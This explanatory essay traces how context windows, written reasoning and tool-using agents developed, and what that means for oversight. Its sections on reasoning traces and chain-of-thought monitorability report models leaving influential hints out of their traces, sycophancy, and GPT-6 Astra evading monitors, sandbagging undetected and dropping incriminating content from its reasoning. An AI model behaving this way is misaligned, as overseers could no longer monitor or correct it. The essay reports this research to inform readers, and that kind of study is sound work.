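If the keys and values don't fit on one chip, developers can spread the text over several. In ring attention, introduced in 2023, each chip holds one stretch of the text with its queries, keys and values. The chip compares its queries with its own keys, passes its keys and values to the next chip, and repeats the comparison with those it receives from the previous chip. After a full circle, every query has been compared with every key it needs. Each chip combines the results using the same running totals as FlashAttention, and it can compute on one block while receiving the next. With sixteen chips, each would have to hold about 20 GB of Llama 3.1 70B's 328 GB of keys and values.

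Sparse attention does reduce the number of comparisons, by skipping most of them. GPT-3 already used it in alternate layers. In a more recent example, most of Google's open Gemma 4 models have five local layers for each global one, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. In a local layer a token attends only to nearby tokens, which reduces the comparisons from about *n*² to *n*·*w*, where *w* is the size of the neighbourhood, as *Primers • Gemma 4* explains. Google's model page, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists a version with 30 layers, a neighbourhood of 1,024 tokens and a window of 256,000. With five global layers out of 30, a full window needs just over a sixth of the comparisons it would need if every layer were global. The local layers can also discard keys and values once they are more than 1,024 tokens old. Google reduces the global layers' storage by up to another 37.5% by sharing it between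 layers and using keys as values.

The five global layers still compare every pair of tokens, so the cost still grows with the square of the context length, only more slowly. DeepSeek's V3.2 models of late 2025 select tokens by content instead of distance. A small component that uses little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Any method that limits which tokens are compared can leave out a relevant one.

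Prefix caching makes it affordable to query long documents repeatedly, just as it does for agents to resend the same text at every step. A user who asks 20 questions about one archive pays full price for it only once. A prompt of 922,000 tokens, the most that GPT-6 Astra accepts, costs $18.44 at OpenAI's list price and $1.84 when it comes from the cache. Google's first version, in May 2024, only halved the price and added an hourly storage charge, whereas Gemini 4 Neon's cached input costs 95% less than new input.

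Finally, a model needs long documents in training to learn to use distant text. Because the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, developers usually train on short texts first and move to longer ones towards the end. Meta raised Llama 3.1's window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens of text. At each stage, it checked that the model had regained its performance on short texts and could find a single sentence planted anywhere in a text of the new length.

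Meta relied more on extrapolation with Llama 4 Scout. It trained the model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and advertised a window almost 40 times as long.

### Thirty-fold growth a year

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold per year since mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. It selected, from 123 models, those whose windows were among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window size against release date.

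The estimate covers two unusual years and includes models well behind the leader. In mid-2023, a model with a 4,000-token window could still make the top ten, which lowers the starting point and raises the estimated growth rate. Among record holders alone, the window grew about 14-fold per year, from Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to Llama 4 Scout's ten million in April 2025. From GPT-3 to the million-token models of late 2026, the average growth is about 2.6-fold per year.

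The trend did not continue. If the longest windows had kept growing 30-fold per year from Llama 4 Scout's ten million tokens, they would have reached about two billion by November 2026, or about 380 million at the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate. Many leading models stayed at one million, half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro offered in May 2024.

Cost is one likely reason context windows have not grown much past a million tokens. In an essay on very long contexts, Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but decided not to release it because it was too expensive. OpenAI still doubles its input-token price for the whole request when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. But Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026 without lengthening the window, so cost may not be the whole explanation. Developers also found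 cheaper ways to continue past the window, such as compaction, and a longer window is hard to sell if the model can't use it well.

A context window longer than a million tokens would have plenty of uses. A million tokens holds ten copies of the first Harry Potter book, but Epoch AI calculates that an agent recording its screen at two images per second, with 250 tokens per image, would fill the window in about half an hour. Ten billion tokens would hold eight months of recording.

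### How much of the window is usable?

Developers can advertise any context window that the system accepts without an error, even though the model may miss or confuse much of the text in it. In December 2023 Anthropic tested whether Claude 2.1 could answer a question from a single sentence buried in a long document, and the model succeeded 27% of the time. When Anthropic started the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the success rate rose to 98%. The model could already find the sentence, so its failures had little to do with the size of the window.

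Epoch AI tried to measure usable input length with two tests. In Fiction.liveBench, the model answers questions about the plots of long stories, and in MRCR, it has to retrieve one passage from a long conversation that also contains similar ones. Accuracy falls as the input gets longer. For each model and test, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crosses 80%. It then averaged the two lengths for each model.

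| Model | Advertised window | 80%-accuracy length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200,000 | 2,530 |
| o3 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

The ranking is more trustworthy than the individual figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 877,000 is an extrapolation, since Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens. Even if MRCR contributed the model's entire window to the average, Fiction.liveBench would have to contribute over 700,000 tokens, more than three times the length of its longest story. Epoch AI acknowledges that such values are less reliable. It also notes that in a harder version of MRCR, with seven distracting similar passages instead of one, the same Gemini model stayed above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

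The figures also vary widely between versions. Epoch AI's data contain four entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025, with lengths of 122,505, 13,643, 25,747 and 876,930 tokens. The first two have the same version date in their names but differ nine-fold. Missing data may explain part of this variation. When a model had taken only one of the two tests, Epoch AI estimated the other result from a fairly weak correlation between them.

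Llama 4 Scout's 464 needs similar caution. It means that the model was already below 80% on inputs of a few pages, not that it works up to token 464 and then breaks down. That is still a poor result for a model with a ten-million-token window.

Reasoning before answering seems to help. Claude Opus 4 rises from 2,530 to 10,562 tokens with what is apparently an 8,000-token reasoning budget, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from about 18,000 to 142,000.

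Programmers ran into the same limits in daily work. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused and stop following instructions when given more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. In June a Hacker News user coined the term "context rot" for the decline in quality as dead ends and distractions pile up, and said it began at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5. These are impressions from people doing different tasks, but they fit Epoch AI's finding that usable length was well below the advertised length and rising quickly.

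Scores from 2026 are much better. Google reports 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks with inputs of between 256,000 and a million tokens. GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, is far harder than finding a single buried sentence. The prompt consists mostly of a long list of links between meaningless labels, in no helpful order. The model might have to name every label that is exactly three links away from a given one, so it has to find the links from the starting label, then the links from each label it reaches, and so on. Missing one link causes errors in the later steps.

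A model that loses track after a few thousand tokens couldn't get a score like that, so the gap between advertised and usable length has narrowed. But Google ran the test itself, and GraphWalks is unusually tidy, because each link is either in the list or not, and its meaning doesn't depend on a remark 400 pages earlier.

Models may also struggle to notice what is missing from a long input. In AbsenceBench (2025), Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues gave models a text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, scored 96% on lists of numbers but only 40% on changes to computer code. The researchers suspect that attention is part of the cause, since a missing passage has no keys for a query to match. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The weakness would matter to anyone using a model to check a long record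 for omissions.

### What this did to "readable" and "narrow"

At 250 words a minute, a person can read GPT-3's full window in about six minutes. A million tokens take 50 hours, more than a working week. The longest output that GPT-6 Astra can write in one request takes over six hours to read, and a call may contain hundreds of requests. A call that fills its window is therefore too long to read in the way Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal needed. Many calls are far shorter, and a supervisor can still read those in full.

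Larger context windows have affected the narrowness of calls less directly. The window no longer forces calls to be narrow, so someone has to choose to keep them that way, and the reasons for doing so have changed.

In the iron-tablet example, a system like Ought's searches 40 studies of 60 paragraphs each for placebos. GPT-3 could not have held even one whole study, so splitting the search into 2,400 calls would have been nearly necessary. At 150 tokens per paragraph, the 40 studies total 360,000 tokens, which now fit into a single request to any of the leading models. That input would cost $7.20 with GPT-6 Astra. Sending the paragraphs one at a time, each with another 150 tokens of instructions, would cost the same, so price doesn't favor either method.

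The single large call can catch errors that only show up across pages, such as a false claim about identical capsules. But the supervisor loses the 2,400 small answers that would have helped locate an error, and the model gets far more material to plan with.

In 2025, developers still had a practical reason to keep inputs small, because models made fewer mistakes with them. As usable length grows, that reason weakens, and the case for narrow calls will increasingly depend on oversight.

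## Why do models write long reasoning before they answer?

A larger context window gives a model room to write more as well as read more. In 2022 researchers found that large models solve many problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought. In 2024 OpenAI began selling models that it had trained to do this at length. A call that used to return a sentence or two could now produce tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer.

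### How writing adds computing power

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, and each layer works on the output of the one before it. Each layer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but no more sequential steps. GPT-3 computes the first token of its answer through 96 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or two thousand.

Writing changes this because the model turns the top layer's result into a token and feeds it back in at the bottom. The second token can build on 192 layers of computation, and the hundredth on 9,600.

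A puzzle with lamps shows why the extra depth matters. Lamp 1 is on, lamp 2 is off, and the others follow these rules:

- Lamp 3 is on unless lamps 1 and 2 are both on.
- Lamp 4 is on unless lamps 1 and 3 are both on.
- Lamp 5 is on unless lamps 3 and 4 are both on.
- Lamp 6 is on unless lamps 3 and 5 are both on.

To answer without writing anything first whether lamp 6 is on, a model has to work out lamps 3, 4 and 5 inside its layers, in that order, since each depends on the one before. A deep network can easily handle four lamps, but it has too few layers to work through a thousand in a row this way. Computer scientists know of no shortcut that works for every such set of rules, and most doubt that one exists. If the model can write before answering, it can write "3 on, 4 off, 5 on, 6 off". For each lamp it has to look up one rule and two earlier results, which attention does well, and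 a thousand lamps take a thousand such steps.

Rules of this one kind are enough to build any digital circuit, so the puzzle is close to the general case. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with *T* intermediate steps can compute whatever a circuit of size *T* can. This holds even if the numbers inside the network have low precision and its width grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how much sequential computation the transformer can do.

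According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends closely on how many it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 20 steps for a million tokens), the gain is small, and many sequential problems may need steps in proportion to the length. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the proofs, in which the model writes down the state and memory contents of the machine it is imitating, then reads them back for the next step.

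These theorems are about what some setting of the network's weights could compute, and training may never find that setting. The limits on models that answer without writing out reasoning also rest on unproved conjectures, though few experts doubt them.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes two experiments from 2021 that support the same conclusion. In the first, a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out its working, but only 5.2% when researchers trained it to give just the answer. In the second, a model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly when it wrote intermediate steps, and 8.8% when it didn't. In the paper's own tests, writing helped only on sequential problems like the lamp puzzle, and not on those that a network of fixed depth can solve in one pass.

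### From prompts to trained reasoning

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model can benefit from writing out its reasoning without extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with the reasoning written out, and the model imitated them. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, from 18% to 57% on school maths problems.

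Wei and colleagues also tested where the gain came from. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or gave its answer before the reasoning, it did about as badly as when it answered directly. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough for these models, which had to write useful reasoning before the answer so that they could draw on it. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the worked examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

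A model prompted in this way imitates the explanations that people write down, which seldom include the dead ends. Researchers at OpenAI wanted to train models to find their own ways of reasoning. According to the company, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 could use chain of thought productively, and this led to the later reasoning models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

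OpenAI released the first product of this work, o1, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI said that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think per question, but said little about the method. It also hid the reasoning from users and showed them a summary. It said it did this partly because of competition and partly because it hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intent, which would work only if it didn't train the model to make the reasoning presentable.

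### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its model DeepSeek-R1 and the method used to train it in January 2025. R1-Zero, an experiment on the way to R1, is more instructive because DeepSeek started from a plain text predictor and gave it no examples of long reasoning.

For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts, 16 in the version DeepSeek later described in *Nature*. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests. The model earned a reward for each correct answer and a second, minor one for putting its reasoning and answer in separately marked sections, but the reasoning itself wasn't scored.

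The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer counts as 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. A detour, a lucky guess and a careful check all get the same credit if they come before a correct answer. When all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves in some attempts but not others.

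Over thousands of rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (77.9% in the *Nature* version), and its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to roughly 10,000. The model began to recheck its work, find mistakes and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not asked it to.

The model's responses probably grew longer partly because it found for itself that longer thinking helps. But a few weeks later, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that a flaw in the training method also rewarded the model for being long-winded when it was wrong. The method divided each attempt's score by the attempt's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens drew only a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens did. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy didn't suffer. They also found that some models already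 went back over their work now and then before this training, so it may have mostly strengthened an existing habit.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to follow and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on several thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), it has become common practice to train first on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Developers have since extended this training to entire runs in which the model uses tools.

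Ought would have called this outcome-based training on a small scale. The call may still be judged on the step it performs, but the reasoning steps inside it are judged only by the answer they lead to. Ought would have made each of those steps a separate call with its own feedback.

### How long did the traces get?

Epoch AI measured the length of models' responses to benchmark questions in April 2025. Responses from reasoning models had been growing about five-fold per year and those from other models about 2.2-fold. Reasoning models wrote roughly eight times as much on average. The five-fold rate is partly an extrapolation, because the first reasoning model was only seven months old at the time. The growth among other models suggests that developers were teaching them to write out steps too, without calling it reasoning.

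By late 2026 the newest models were writing less, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal test built from long projects in fields such as consulting and finance, while using 22% fewer output tokens. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its prices by 20% for new tokens and 60% for cached ones, but those cuts don't fully explain the drop in cost, so the model presumably used fewer tokens on that test too.

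A company reported these figures about its own product. The "output tokens" include commands and finished documents as well as reasoning, so the figures don't show that the reasoning traces in particular got shorter. Still, developers have good reasons to want shorter traces. Users pay for every token and wait for it, and a stronger network can compute more in its layers before it has to output any text.

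### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning has never guaranteed a better answer. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and then did worse than if they had answered directly. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) makes the more general point that noisy intermediate steps can lead a model to a worse answer despite the additional computation. In the lamp puzzle, for example, if the model writes "4 on" by mistake, it will look up that value as readily as a correct one, so its answer for every later lamp that depends on lamp 4 may also be wrong.

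Reasoning models can do worse on some tasks the longer they reason. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues looked for such tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One question describes an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude models tended to get more distracted by the probability as their reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but were more likely to treat a question as a famous problem that it only resembled.

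Ryan Liu and colleagues tested language models on tasks from psychology that people do worse on when they have to explain themselves. In one, the participant sees strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar and has to judge whether new strings fit. On this task, an early version of o1 scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o did without reasoning.

The researchers picked these tasks because they expected longer reasoning to do harm on them, so the results don't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Wrong answers often come with longer traces because hard questions produce both, so showing that length itself does harm requires varying it on the same question, as Gema and colleagues did.

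### The end of "shallow"

A reasoning model can do much more sequential computation in one call than earlier models could. A 50-token answer from GPT-3 involves at most 4,800 layers in sequence. DeepSeek's network has 61 layers, so a 10,000-token trace can involve 610,000. That is enough for the model to compare several courses of action, estimate how a reviewer would react to each and choose one before it starts its answer.

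Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted shallow calls because they feared computation that nobody could inspect. Written reasoning partly eases that concern, because any chain of computation longer than the model's stack of layers has to pass through the text. Attention lets later tokens use what the lower layers computed for earlier ones, but only the choice of token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. GPT-3 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries less than 16 bits of information. When GPT-3 answered in five words, it left no written record of its computation, though there was little computation to record.

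Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in their July position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that written reasoning offers an opportunity for safety, because developers can watch the traces of systems that reason in human language for signs that they intend to misbehave. They expect such monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and think that developers could lose the ability to monitor through careless decisions. According to TNW (2026), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere signed the paper. They asked developers to measure how well their models can be monitored, publish the results with each release and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

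A person would need half an hour to read a 10,000-token trace, so the monitor is usually another language model. Although the trace is legible, the call isn't readable in the sense used in the short-call premise, and the supervisor now has to trust the monitor.

### Do traces show what drove the answer?

Even when a model reasons in text, the text can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very likely caused the switch, so a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

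That is less bad for monitoring than it looks, because following a hint takes hardly any computation. A model can do it within its layers and write a plausible argument for the answer afterwards. When Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints hard enough that the model had to work through several steps to use them, the traces nearly always showed the model using them. METR got a similar result, which is roughly what the theory would predict. Traces are a poor guide to quick influences on an answer, but a much better guide to anything that takes a lot of working out, as elaborate plans presumably do.

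*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers could predict a model's final answer from the opening of its reasoning trace. So on easy questions, much of the later text may contribute little to the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the broadest tests of that year. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This standard is less strict than the one Chen and colleagues used, because a monitor can use any clue. Across 24 test environments, monitors given the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than those given only actions and answers. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, with one clear exception in a test of whether a trace reveals that the model is telling users what they want to hear.

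In OpenAI's tests, models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Chen and colleagues had found that traces which left out the hint were longer, on average, than those which mentioned it. The two findings are probably compatible, because OpenAI compared the same models at different reasoning settings, while Chen and colleagues compared traces within one setting, where a trace may be long just because the question was hard.

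OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a small model with long reasoning can roughly match a larger one with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor. However, the small model uses more computing power and is slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. Still, the result supports the 2024 commenter who preferred a weaker text generator with more reasoning to a stronger one alone.

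Questioning the model afterwards also helped. OpenAI asked models whether they had, for instance, used a hint, and let the monitor read both the reply and the new reasoning behind it. The reasoning revealed more than the reply.

### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning without writing

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety lab, tested how much models can do without writing out their reasoning by having them answer maths problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes, and he estimated that this length was doubling about every nine months. The figure gives a rough idea of how much reasoning a model can do where a monitor can't see it, though these were fairly easy problems, and solving them is much simpler than planning something harmful.

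In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning traces and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

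OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It therefore thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the results from 2025.

Astra's shorter traces can't fully explain its lower monitorability. According to the documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so a monitor could usually learn less from an Astra trace than from a Sol trace of the same length.

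Astra's design may also have made long computation less dependent on written text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped transformer, so a token can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This adds sequential steps without adding text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that loops can do this very efficiently, for example when working out whether a list of one-way links connects two points. A network can join links into stretches of two, then four, then eight, so about 20 rounds would cover a route of a million links. That few written steps probably couldn't solve the problem.

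The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the looping technique used in Astra and take it further, until nobody could follow the reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

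OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines the causes more systematically, tracking what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

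They call both quantities imperfect proxies, and there is some evidence for that. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces did not always do better in tests of evading monitors. But results from direct tests have changed in the same direction as the proxies. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. He thinks monitoring the reasoning has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

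The case for reading long traces as a view of the model's planning was strongest for the models of 2025, because those models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. As networks become able to do more before they write, they depend less on written reasoning. A call with a short trace may then show as little of how the model reached its answer as a GPT-3 call did, even though it involves far more computation.

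Developers could make traces easier to monitor by running smaller models for longer and accepting what OpenAI calls a "tax", or by training for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying one. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested. The models' traces had previously become less useful to monitors, in one case because the model had been trained to keep its reasoning short.

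## How did one call come to include hundreds of tool steps?

A model that can write out its reasoning can also write commands for a scaffold to run. In the iron-tablet example, an ordinary program decided which call to make next and what input to give it. Between 2021 and 2025, developers handed most of those decisions to the model, until it could search, read and calculate hundreds of times before returning control to the user.

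### WebGPT started afresh at every step

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The scaffold gave the model a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a list of past actions. The model replied with one command, such as to search, click or save a passage as a quotation. The scaffold carried out the command and sent an updated summary in a fresh request, so the summary was the model's only memory of what it had done.

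The table shows how WebGPT might have handled a question about iron tablets, with illustrative details.

| Request | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and an empty browser | Search iron tablets tiredness without anaemia |
| 2 | The question, its past action and a page of search results | Clicked on link 2 |
| 3 | The question, its past actions and the start of a trial report | Quote: fatigue fell further in the iron group |
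| 4 | The question, its past actions and the same page | End: Answer |
| 5 | The question and the saved quotation | The answer, with a reference |

The model chose the commands and could end the search at any time. The scaffold determined what went into each summary, limited browsing to 100 actions, and carried only the quotations forward for writing the final answer. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

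### ReAct kept the whole record

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) kept the text from earlier steps and added to it. It used Google's PaLM, mostly without further training, and put a few worked examples in the prompt in which a person had written down thoughts as well as actions. PaLM continued the pattern with a thought and an action. The scaffold ran the action, added the result to the end of the text and had the model continue from there.

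Here is an illustrative run in which the model checks the claim that iron supplements help only people with anaemia.

| Thought | Action | Result added by the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| I need to read about iron supplements. | search[Iron supplement] | The first five sentences of the Wikipedia article |
| These don't mention people without anaemia. | lookup[fatigue] | The next sentence containing "fatigue" |
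| It reports a benefit without anaemia, so the claim is false. | finish[REFUTES] | – |

The scaffold offered only these three kinds of action and stopped after five steps on claims like this one, or seven on questions that needed several articles. Longer runs didn't help. The model needed all seven steps for fewer than 1% of the several-article questions it got right.

Looking things up raised accuracy on claims to 60.9%, from 56.3% with reasoning alone, but slightly lowered it on questions that required several articles. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on those questions. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and a frequent one was repeating the same thoughts and actions.

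*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused the improvement. In tests on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, success depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If that is right, prompting was a poor basis for long runs, since nobody can write a closely matching example for every task.

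### AutoGPT and function calling

AutoGPT applied much the same loop to open-ended goals in the spring of 2023. A user typed a goal, and the program had GPT-4 propose a command, ran it and put the result into the next prompt. For the iron question, the model might propose a web search, then a file for its notes, then a second search based on those notes. The model now chose the sub-tasks as well as the actions, and decided when it had reached the goal. AutoGPT often repeated the same steps without making progress.

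In June 2023, OpenAI made tool use a standard feature of its models (*Function calling and other API updates*). As Willison explains, a developer could now send descriptions of functions along with the prompt, and the model could reply with a structured request to use one. The developer's code then ran the function and passed the result back to the model. Willison called this effectively an implementation of ReAct.

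Suppose a developer has described a function that finds medical studies. Given the iron question, the model might return:

`{"name": "find_studies", "arguments": {"topic": "iron and fatigue", "design": "randomised"}}`

The developer's program looks up the studies and returns, say, three titles. The model can then answer or request another search. The model decides when to call a function and with what arguments, but the developer defines the functions and decides whether to run them. Because the calls were structured, scaffolds no longer had to extract commands from free text, but models still had to learn how to conduct a long search.

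### Tools inside the reasoning

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had thought at length without tools. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced o3 and o4-mini, which it said it had trained by reinforcement learning both to use tools and to reason about when to use them (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed in May. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that previous Claude models did all their reasoning before calling tools, whereas the new ones could alternate between the two.

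In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how California's energy use this summer will compare with last year's. The model can search for data, write a program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. The work might go like this, with illustrative details.

| Reasoning | Tool step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I need figures for both summers. | Search for the state's energy data | Figures for last year only |
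| Another agency may have this year's. | Search again | Monthly figures up to June |
| A forecast should allow for the weather. | Run a program using temperature data | A forecast ten times too high |
| One column is in different units. | Run a corrected program | A plausible forecast and a graph |

The model then writes its answer. The user never mentioned the weather, and no programmer planned the second search. The scaffold supplies the tools, runs the commands and enforces any limits, and the model makes the remaining decisions in a single call. In April 2025 such a call typically took less than a minute.

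### How many steps in a row?

Developers' own figures for consecutive steps are not very comparable. At the launch of o3, a presenter said OpenAI had seen the model use "like 600 tool calls in a row", according to a transcript on Coconote. This is an anecdote about one run, and the count doesn't show how much useful work the model did, since a model stuck in a loop can also make 600 calls.

Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4 for work that takes "thousands of steps", but gave no step count from an actual run of such work. In its notes on one test, in which the model handles customers' requests, Anthropic said it had raised the limit from 30 steps to 100 to make room for extra thinking. Most runs still finished in under 30 steps, and only one went past 50.

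In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI claimed in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that its new open model could make 200 to 300 sequential tool calls without human help. According to the model card hosted by NVIDIA (2025), earlier models degrade after 30 to 50 steps. That claim is about staying coherent, so it needn't conflict with o3's 600 tool calls, but it comes from the developer.

In the 2026 Horizon experiment, the agent processed 1.9 billion tokens in seven weeks. One request to Claude Opus 5.5 can contain at most a million tokens, so the agent must have sent at least about 1,900 requests. The real number was probably several times higher, since few requests would have reached that limit.

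| Date | System | Steps | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | 100 | A limit set by the scaffold | Nakano and colleagues |
| October 2022 | ReAct | 7 | A limit set by the scaffold | Yao and colleagues |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 600 | One observed run | Coconote |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | mostly under 30 | Runs in one test, with a limit of 100 | Anthropic |
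| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 200–300 | The developer's claim | Moonshot AI |
| Autumn 2026 | Horizon | over 1,900 requests | A lower bound for a run of seven weeks | Calculated from Wuhrmann and colleagues |

### Training on whole runs

With prompting, models imitated a handful of examples. Yao and colleagues also collected 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in a correct answer and trained smaller models to imitate them. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters did better than a prompted model with 62 billion.

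Reinforcement learning goes further because the model keeps generating new runs as it improves. The model works on a task for many steps, and when it stops, a checker scores the end state, for example by running a program's tests. DeepSeek's method for mathematical answers applies directly. The model attempts each task several times, and a run's advantage is again its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Every token the model wrote, in both reasoning and commands, gets its run's advantage. The record also includes the commands' results, but training skips them because the model didn't write them.

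Suppose an agent has to repair a program that miscalculates dates, and a run scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The four scores below have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Run | Steps | What the agent did | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
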